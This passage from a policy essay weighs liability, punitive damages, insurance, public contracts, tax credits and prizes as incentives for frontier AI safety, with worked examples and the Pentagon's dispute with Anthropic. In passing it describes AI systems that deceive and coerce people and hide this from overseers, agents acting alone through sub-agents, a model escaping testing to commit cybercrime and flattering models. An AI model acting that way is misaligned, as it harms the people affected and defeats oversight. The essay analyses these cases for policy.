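Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Trahan's draft would change developers' incentives most, because it is the only one that follows the strict rule throughout.

### Disasters too large to pay for

Even strict liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm it could not pay for. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. It ignores the part of a possible judgment that exceeds what it has. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which makes the expected harm $10 million. If the developer and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion, its expected liability is only $200,000, so it would not buy a $1 million safeguard that removed the whole risk.

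Even a large developer may be unable to pay for the harm from a disaster, because its market value consists largely of profits that investors expect in future, and these could disappear in the same disaster. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies currently tend to cover at most around $10 billion. A company can also run its riskiest work through a subsidiary that owns very little.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts award damages for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited damage in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. His example is a system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial and hides this from its human overseers. Such a system might have done far more harm if it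 had a more ambitious goal, and the people who deployed it could not have been sure that the harm would be limited.

In the example, suppose the conduct that creates the $10 million expected loss also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident that the company can pay for. Each such accident must then carry $1 billion in punitive damages to make the company's expected payment $10 million (1% of $1 billion).

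Weil's formula gives the same answer if a court reads it in one particular way. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he sets a victim's punitive damages, S, at

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable disasters, C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is all the compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. The last fraction gives more weight to accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of disaster, and it equals 1 for an average accident.

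If the small accident injures one person and does $1 million of harm, C_T is 1% of that, or $10,000. The victim's loss is 100 times C_T, so S is 100 × $10 million, or $1 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system has actually done. C_T would then be $1 million and S would fall to $10 million, so the company would expect to pay only $100,000 for a risk worth $10 million.

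Weil's figures for the drug trial have the same problem. He assumes a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and divides the expected loss of $2 billion among 100 injured participants, at $20 million each. This charges the company for the whole risk only if the trial was certain to fail. If the chance of failure was one in ten, the company would expect to pay $200 million. A court that wants companies to face the full risk has to divide the expected loss by the chance of failure, as in the standard correction.

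Weil's reasoning in *Your AI Breaks It?* fits the $1 billion figure. He writes that if 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable one. A 1 in 100 chance of a near miss and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe give that ratio, and $1 trillion divided by 1,000 is $1 billion.

On this reading, the formula also rewards the right precautions. A developer that halved the chance of small accidents without making a disaster less likely would owe $2 billion per accident and still expect to pay $10 million. If it halved the chance of a disaster instead, it would expect to pay $5 million. But a developer that eliminated small accidents altogether would pay nothing, however likely a disaster remained.

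### Objections to Weil's proposal

The proposal works only if there are enough near misses. If there were only 10 for every catastrophe, each would have to lead to $100 billion in damages, which would bankrupt the company in the example. Weil accepts that developers who expected few near misses would have too little reason to take care, and that other measures might then be necessary. The disagreement over whether small AI accidents will come before large ones therefore matters as much for liability as for regulation.

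American law is also a serious obstacle. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. He thinks a statute is more likely to change this than the courts are. But the Constitution would also limit awards under a statute, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's drug trial, and would be 1,000 to 1 for $1 billion in punitive damages after a $1 million accident. It is only 3 to 1 in the standard correction, which adds $30 million to $10 million.

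Estimating the risk may be even harder. Judges would decide whether the law allows punitive damages, and juries would set the amount after hearing experts who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. Weil told AXRP that juries only need to be right on average, because companies respond to the damages they expect to pay.

That answer works only if companies can pay the larger awards. If half of all juries awarded $100 million and half awarded $1.9 billion, the average would be the correct $1 billion. But a firm that could pay no more than $1 billion would expect to pay only $550 million, because it could not pay the high awards in full.

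Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts might struggle to find small harms that reliably indicate a larger danger, and that their estimates of the risk would vary widely and miss much of the available information. Companies might then consider good lawyers a safer investment than safeguards. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk requires estimating the risk, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did because it has seen how the system failed. This is fair, but a jury has to turn its estimate into a sum of money, whereas a regulator can act on a rough ranking of dangers.

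### Whether liability can replace regulation

Trump's adviser David Sacks told developers in September to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar position before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026. In *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, Bracken (2026) quotes him as saying that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" and that Congress should not give them "a blank check on liability".

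Bessent also told the committee that AI companies were asking for a liability waiver in exchange for slowing down, but in his essay Amodei had asked for a waiver from antitrust law. Bessent's claim has more support in the case of OpenAI, which had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent repeated the claim on CNBC on 21 September and said the companies "can slow down any time they want to".

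A good argument for relying on liability is that a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to invent better precautions, whereas a rule can require only precautions that already exist. Liability also covers dangers that legislators did not foresee.

But Sacks and Bessent rely on existing law. Weil, who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI policy, argues that this law is inadequate in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

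Causation is also hard to prove. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents, which reproduce protected material on a large scale. The victim cannot sue software, the user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety design as evidence of what the people behind it intended or neglected. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who pays for the damage an agent causes or how careful a developer has to be.

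Lawsuits are also slow. Almost two years passed between the death of Megan Garcia's son and the settlement of her case. A clear statute would help because companies could respond to it before any case reached a verdict. Without one, a developer may release several generations of models before it learns how much it will have to pay for harm caused by the first.

For some harms, nobody has a practical right to sue. *The Limits of Liability* (Weil, 2024) gives political disinformation as one example. In another, a developer publishes its model's weights, which helps competitors catch up and pushes another company to hurry. If that company's system then hurts someone, the victim cannot realistically sue the first developer. Weil adds that the law shields many governments from lawsuits, and that officials care more about political consequences than financial ones.

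Liability works best for harms that are moderately large and easy to trace, such as an agent destroying a customer's records. It works least well for catastrophes, the harms that most justify testing before release. Weil does not object to rules requiring such testing as long as victims remain free to sue. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas considers it premature to rely on existing tort law while standards for AI are still forming. He supports a federal moratorium on state rules, which Weil (2025) opposes in *The Case for AI Liability*.

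### Shields for developers who meet a standard

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they met a standard set in advance. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when their product makes an error while a professional such as a doctor or lawyer is using it, if they had published certain technical information about the product. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified them.

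A shield has the same weakness as negligence. In the example above, a developer that did the standard testing would be safe from lawsuits and could ignore the remaining $30 million of harm. Anthropic proposed something similar in a 2024 letter on California's SB 1047. Under its proposal, a developer would be liable for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objected that nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, so best practice may not be good enough. Amodei's more recent view is that companies should stay liable for carelessness even if they obey every AI law, which would rule out a full shield.

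Supporters of shields have a point about certainty. A small company that cannot predict what a jury will call reasonable may give up a useful product, while a large one can afford to go to court. But with a shield, the loss falls on people who are often less able to prevent it. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* likens today's supporters of AI liability to earlier reformers of tort law, grants that they have a point, and asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should carry all the risk.

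A presumption would be a better compromise than immunity. A developer that met the standard would be presumed not liable, but a victim could still win by showing that the developer knew of a danger the standard had missed. The developer would then have a reason both to meet the standard and to act on what its own tests revealed. Much would depend on who wrote the standard and how often they updated it.

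Congress could also replace state liability law with a federal duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Whether victims would gain depends on whether they could sue over a breach themselves or would have to wait for the government to act. The White House's own proposal would stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. That would remove one route to liability, which is hard to reconcile with Bessent's testimony.

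A narrower liability shield could help regulators find out about accidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, asked agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. In October the task force had threatened companies with unspecified consequences for reporting late. Companies might otherwise stay silent because California has used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. If the protection covers only penalties from regulators, a company could report an accident without being fined but would still have to compensate the victims.

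## Insurance

A developer that harms someone may not pay damages for years, and by then the managers who skipped a safeguard may have left. An insurer collects a premium every year and can raise it when it learns that a customer has become more dangerous. Insurance can therefore turn a distant, uncertain loss into a regular bill. It can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm the company causes.

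### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps whatever it doesn't pay out in claims, so it gains from preventing accidents. It can inspect customers, refuse to cover firms that lack certain safeguards, charge safer firms less, and reject claims from customers that broke the policy's conditions. Insurers also study how losses happen. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates the safety of cars. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute's ratings stay accurate because insurers lose money when the ratings are wrong, and that auditors chosen by AI developers would not have this incentive.

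Suppose a developer expects claims of $20 million a year, and a safeguard costing $10 million a year would cut them to $8 million. If the premium covers only expected claims, leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, it starts at $20 million. If the insurer can verify the safeguard, the premium falls by $12 million, so the developer adopts it and saves a net $2 million a year. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium stays at $20 million either way, and the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

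An uninsured developer that could pay all its claims would have bought the safeguard, so insurance without verification makes the public less safe. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

| Developer's position | What the $10 million safeguard saves it | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay all claims | $12 million | Yes |
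| Insured, safeguard verified | $12 million | Yes |
| Insured, safeguard not verified | Nothing | No |
| Uninsured, able to pay only a quarter of claims | $3 million | No |

Insurers often limit moral hazard by making the customer pay part of each claim. Here, the developer would have to bear more than five sixths of the loss before the safeguard paid for itself, which would leave the developer with very little insurance. Verification works better, but inspections costing more than $2 million would wipe out the gain.

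Insurance could do the most good for the developer that can pay only a quarter of its claims, because full cover with verification would give it a reason to buy the safeguard. But that developer would not voluntarily pay a $20 million premium when it expects to pay only $5 million in damages without insurance. This is the standard argument for making insurance compulsory. Texas introduced a similar requirement for oil and gas producers, and the economist Judson Boomhower found that small producers did less environmental damage afterwards.

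### When insurance would make developers safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets two conditions for insurance to reduce harm overall. Firms must already have too little incentive to be careful, in a way that an insurer can correct, and the insurer's efforts must outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. The evidence is mixed. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, but another found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance.

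The second condition is easier to meet when an insurer has a few large customers and could lose a great deal on any one of them, because it then can't rely on raising prices after an accident. Clear, strict liability also helps, because it makes valid claims harder to defeat. An insurer gains as much from defeating a valid claim as from preventing the injury, so a lawyer who cut successful claims by $12 million for a fee of $1 million would be a better investment than the safeguard. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cyber insurers whose lawyers, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, kept investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, so the company couldn't learn from the accident.

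Before this research, Trout had treated developers' inability to pay as the main problem. To test that view, Trout asked whether an unexpected bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, would bankrupt a developer. It almost certainly wouldn't bankrupt Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. It plausibly would have bankrupted many start-ups in 2025, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue has since grown enormously, so the bill is now less likely to bankrupt it. But the test measures only how much insurance could add to a company's ability to pay, and a company that survives a $20 billion bill still couldn't pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

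Trout therefore puts more weight on other problems. Developers are racing each other, each pays for safety research that also helps its rivals, and one company's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation. The developer most willing to hurry is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer covering several developers would gain from research that made all of them safer, and it wouldn't lose customers to a rival AI model during that research.

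Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but probably won't without government intervention. The article recommends compulsory cover only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer. Trout sees little reason to require cover for ordinary product failures, because customers already punish those and insurers have begun to cover them. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophic risk is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. About seven months after the article was published, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but did far less damage than Trout had in mind.

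Trout makes a persuasive case for where insurance could help, but doesn't estimate how much it could help. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, although AIUC did not fund the research.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Most businesses bought their liability policies before insurers had thought much about generative AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions. Some policies explicitly cover AI losses and others exclude them, while many older ones don't mention AI and may or may not pay. American courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to rewrite them.

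The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, has introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Policyholder Pulse quotes the broadest, CG 40 47, which removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. According to Carrier Management (2026), a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use the new wording. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought permission for AI exclusions, though AIG said it then had no plans to use them. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* explains that some insurers go further than ISO and exclude any loss that involves AI.

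*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that insurance exclusions could discourage businesses from using AI. These exclusions don't necessarily make AI less safe. A solvent company that loses its cover has to pay for the harm itself, so it has a full incentive to buy the safeguard, as in the first row of the table. But if a company can't pay, its victims lose their compensation and it still has too little reason to take care.

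Other insurers, including Munich Re, Chubb and start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo, see the gap as an opportunity and sell AI cover. AIUC has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which covers areas such as security, reliability and privacy. The company attacks a customer's system to see whether it misbehaves, scores the results and issues a certificate if the system passes. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that customers such as ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, buy cover for the three to five risks that worry them most. The policy depends partly on the score, and Fortune (2025) describes better terms for companies that pass.

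These sales show that some buyers want proof of safety. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* argues that AI suppliers need insurance to win contracts and will adopt insurers' safeguards to get it. But the policies are too new to show whether certified systems cause fewer losses. AIUC judges the safeguards, but traditional insurers currently carry the risk on its policies, so AIUC would not pay for most of the losses if it judged badly. Those insurers therefore have to check AIUC's work as well as the customer's.

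Frontier developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though another source said the figure was much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

Developers could insure one another instead. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund shared safety research. In Trout's earlier version of the proposal, members would pay premiums based on how risky they are and how much they do with AI. Trout works in AI insurance, as do Kvist and Dattani, who co-founded AIUC.

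Members of a mutual insurer would watch one another because they share the cost of each other's claims. Suppose five developers of equal size form a mutual, and one of them could spend $30 million on a safeguard that would cut the mutual's expected claims by $50 million. If all five paid equal premiums, that developer would save only $10 million and wouldn't buy the safeguard. The other four would save $40 million between them, so they have a reason to inspect that developer and raise its premium until it buys the safeguard.

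The proposal draws heavily on the American nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry set up a private regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants. Plant owners also created a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). An owner must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. Trout (2025) recounts how INPO once brought down two top executives at a plant owner by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

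That regulator could revoke a plant's licence, but no American agency has comparable power over frontier developers. NEIL also mainly insures owners against damage to their own plants, so the owners have a direct reason to want strict inspections. An AI mutual would mostly cover harm to other people, for which its members might escape liability. The members would therefore share an interest in contesting liability as well as in preventing harm.

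Nuclear history also suggests that making firms share losses may not be enough to make them monitor one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier developers share liability for catastrophes, in the hope that they would monitor one another and form mutuals, as large American law firms have done. In 1975, Congress made nuclear operators share the cost of major accidents, but they would pay only after one happened. Trout points out that the operators didn't build an effective system for policing one another until Three Mile Island had frightened them and they had begun paying premiums in advance.

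A mutual might also look like a cartel. The federal McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much antitrust law, but Trout notes that it doesn't protect boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a competitor. A policy that paid only if members delayed their releases would carry much the same legal risk as an agreement to pause.

If developers won't form a mutual, Trout would have the government require catastrophe cover and, if necessary, make insurers provide it jointly. A large company can satisfy a loosely written law without any outside check by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout would therefore bar captives that insure only their owner. But if few other insurers offered cover, they could keep a new developer out of the market by refusing to sell it a policy, so a compulsory scheme would need a right of appeal, as a licensing agency would.

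### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but there have been no AI catastrophes. Trout considers this less serious than it sounds, because testers can attack an AI system repeatedly at low cost, which nobody can do to a nuclear reactor. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s also had few accidents to work from, but they estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation. Trout says this was roughly right, while the government's estimate was one in 20,000 years. This record is encouraging, but a reactor runs for decades and AI developers replace their models within months, so an insurer may still be studying one model when its customer releases the next.

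Many claims arriving at once may be a harder problem. An insurer with 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in any year, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are unrelated, $200 million would cover them in almost every year. If all the customers rely on the same AI model and its failures hit all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but an insurer that had set aside $200 million would be ruined.

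In *The coverage gap*, AI Central cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. They might not be able to absorb thousands of claims caused by a fault in a widely used model. An insurer can reduce this danger by limiting how many of its customers use the same model, but only a few developers supply the leading models.

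### Whether the government should cover the largest losses

A government backstop is a promise to pay insured losses above a certain level. After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, many stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it, which held up construction projects whose lenders required that cover. The United States then created a terrorism backstop. An insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its annual premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest, up to a limit for the whole programme. Each year the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate their losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends copying this exercise for AI, which would at least make insurers think about AI disasters before they happened.

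*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover for frontier developers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal cover for the most extreme losses. Supporters of federal cover argue that the government would have to help victims of a very large disaster anyway, and that by promising this help in advance, it could require safeguards from developers and charge them for the risk.

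The main objection is moral hazard at the taxpayer's expense. In the earlier example, a release had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer and its insurers could pay $20 billion. A government that covered the other $980 billion should charge $9.8 million for that release, which is its share of the expected harm. If it charged nothing, the developer would face only $200,000 of the $10 million expected harm, and insurers might cover releases they would otherwise refuse. The terrorism programme charges insurers no premium in advance, so it would be a poor model for this part of the scheme.

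To charge the right amount, officials need to estimate the risk. If they put the chance at 1 in a million when it was really 1 in 100,000, they would charge a tenth of what they should, and developers would have a reason to encourage the mistake. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high rate of interest but use their money to cover losses if a specified disaster happens. Investors would demand more interest from a developer they considered careless, and the government could use that rate as an outside estimate of the risk when checking its own price.

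## Public purchasing, subsidies, prizes and taxes

A government backstop would spend public money after a disaster. Governments can also use money beforehand by buying only from careful developers, paying for safety research, rewarding results or taxing risky releases. None of these tools forbids anything. For this reason, *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that rewards are more realistic than mandates in the United States, where policymakers worry that restrictions would help China. But rewards may have to be large. In the worked example, a careful release needed a subsidy of 25, although care cost only 10.

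### Safety conditions in public contracts

A government can refuse to buy an AI system unless its developer accepts outside tests, reports incidents or builds in certain safeguards. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million from a public contract that requires a safeguard costing $20 million. The developer would build the safeguard, but might leave it out of the version it sells to private customers. If making a separate government version would cost $15 million, the developer would sell the safeguarded version to everyone if the safeguard lost it $5 million in private sales, but would keep two versions if it lost $40 million.

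Conditions on a company spread to its other customers more easily than conditions on its product. A developer that secures its computers for one customer has secured them for all, but it can switch off a filter for private buyers. Developers already make separate versions for governments. Since March 2025, Anthropic has supplied American national security agencies with Claude Gov, which has fewer limits on use than its commercial models.

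Public purchasing has changed private products before. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for low power use, and manufacturers soon built the feature into machines for everyone. Arbel says that American tax breaks for efficient appliances similarly led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products, but gives no figures. An AI safeguard that protects strangers would probably spread less, because it doesn't save its owner money as an efficient machine does.

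Someone also has to check that suppliers comply, and agencies often rely on the supplier's word. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. The law firm Baker Botts imagines a 200-person company that sells document software under this clause. The company would have to certify that its AI provider follows every provision, although it uses the provider's model on standard terms it can't negotiate. Lying would be risky, because the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss and gives whistleblowers a share, which would offer AI employees a reward that California's SB 53 doesn't. But the small company may not know whether its provider complies.

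### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) used its purchasing power to get limits on its use of AI removed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. They existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude.

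On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

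The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions about much the same events.

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A provision on sabotage by "an adversary" | A 2018 act on sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
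| Was Claude a supply chain risk? | No: Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the department had it | Yes: built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users |
| Result | The designation under this law and the wider bans were unlawful | The department may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

The D.C. Circuit appeals court decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed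 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

The department was understandably concerned that a supplier with a say over how the armed forces use a system might object in the middle of an operation. But it could have bought from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer called this the less intrusive measure that Congress requires agencies to consider first. The government replied that it had needed to act quickly.

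Other developers could see that refusing one customer's terms might cost much more than the contract. The agreement was worth at most about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The company expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" that year if the wider bans stood, including at least half its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department as Anthropic's relationship with the department broke down.

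Fear of the designation discourages even lawful uses of Claude. Government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside defence, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But after the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

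The appeals court counted the model's built-in restrictions as evidence of a security risk, which gives a developer that wants defence contracts a reason to build in fewer restrictions, including ones unrelated to weapons. The California court had examined one example, in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

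Developers could also draw a more hopeful lesson, because Anthropic kept both limits and continued to grow. By April, other parts of the government were discussing how to use its Mythos model. But a court order protected most of Anthropic's business, and a smaller company might not have survived long enough to get one.

Civilian purchasing briefly moved in the same direction as the Pentagon. The General Services Administration's draft clause would have given the government a licence "for any lawful Government purpose" that overrode suppliers' safety policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that a revised proposal in June pulled back from this. The law firm PilieroMazza says the new version covers only contracts in which a language model processes government data.

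### Tax credits and relabelled research

Arbel uses the term "catalytic regulation" for a set of rewards that includes a tax credit for safety research. A company would qualify by spending money on such research, and auditors would check its claims. With a 20% credit, $100 million of safety research would cost a developer $80 million. Frontier developers already have plenty of money, so the credit is meant to change how they spend it. Arbel says OpenAI's long-term safety team got only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, instead of the promised 20%.

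Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs won approval in the following decades, though not only because of the credit, since the act also gave each drug seven years without direct competition. American law generally defines a rare disease as one affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the country, so officials could tell fairly easily which drugs qualified. Safety research has no similar numerical threshold for deciding which work qualifies.

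Suppose a developer already spends $400 million a year on making its agents follow instructions more reliably. By calling this safety research, it could collect an $80 million subsidy without doing anything new. Arbel concedes that safety is hard to separate from general capability and that many safety tests largely measure the latter, but argues that companies already spend so heavily on capabilities that diverting a modest subsidy to them would be irrational. That argument doesn't address relabelling, which is easier because the company doesn't have to divert any money.

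Officials could pay only for safety spending above a company's past level. They would need to apply the same definition to both years, or a relabelled project would look like new spending. They could also have outside researchers examine a random sample of projects and judge whether each would have been worth doing for commercial reasons alone. Many cases would remain doubtful. An agent that doesn't sabotage its task, for example, is both safer and easier to sell. A credit limited to outside testing and published safety tools would miss some good research but lead to fewer disputes about what qualifies.

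Arbel would also give customers a credit, perhaps 10%, for using AI services with a safety certificate. This would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to get certified. But the credit could be expensive. Businesses pay OpenAI about $20 billion a year, so if all that spending qualified, the credit would cost $2 billion a year for OpenAI's customers alone, many of whom would have bought the service anyway. If the certificate were weak, the credit would also subsidise the use of unsafe systems.

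Arbel also proposes a presidential medal for safety research, modeled on the Baldrige award for quality. It would cost almost nothing. One analysis put the Baldrige award's benefits at about 820 times its cost, but the federal agency that runs the award commissioned that analysis, and firms that compete for the award are probably better managed to begin with.

### Prizes for measured safety

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), written for the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes that the European Union award prizes for AI safety. Officials would set a series of safety milestones and pay a fixed sum to the first developer to reach each one. Developers that lost one prize could still compete for the next. A milestone might require a model to state facts correctly when a user asks it to.

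A developer could game a simple measure. If officials counted forbidden words, for example, the developer could train its model to avoid those words, but the model could still give dangerous answers. Rehse and Valet therefore propose adversarial testing, in which challengers try to make the model misbehave and other people confirm whether they succeeded. Using many testers with different methods should make the test harder to prepare for.

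The winner of a safety prize must also be useful, because the safest model would be one that never answered anything. Rehse and Valet suggest judging usefulness through public comparisons like those on Chatbot Arena, where people see answers from two models without knowing which is which and pick the better one. They consider this hard to game. But the users whose ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people were also choosing the answers they liked, so models can win public votes through charm as well as quality.

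Setting the size of the prize is also difficult, because developers gain by exaggerating their costs. Under the ZEW plan, officials would ask a random group of registered developers what minimum reward would make them compete and how much they would pay for advanced chips. Each developer would then be offered chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated its costs would tend to be matched with one whose plans really were expensive, and so would be offered chips at too high a price. Rehse and Valet admit that participants might not understand the scheme or might collude. Collusion is a serious risk when so few companies work at the frontier.

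They compare their plan to an advance purchase commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, in which donors guaranteed a price for doses of a working vaccine that poor countries wanted. Like the AI prize, the commitment let companies choose their methods and would have cost donors little if nobody had succeeded. But suitable vaccines were already at a late stage of development, so the commitment is better evidence that guaranteed sales speed up production than that they lead to breakthroughs. Donors also paid per dose, so a company would have earned nothing from a vaccine that nobody used, whereas an AI developer could win a milestone prize for a model that never reaches a customer.

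A prize would probably be a stronger incentive for universities and small firms than for the largest developers. In the earlier example, a company of OpenAI's size gained about $76 million by releasing a model a week early. At that rate, a $100 million prize would barely make up for a nine-day delay.

### Taxes on risk and levies for research

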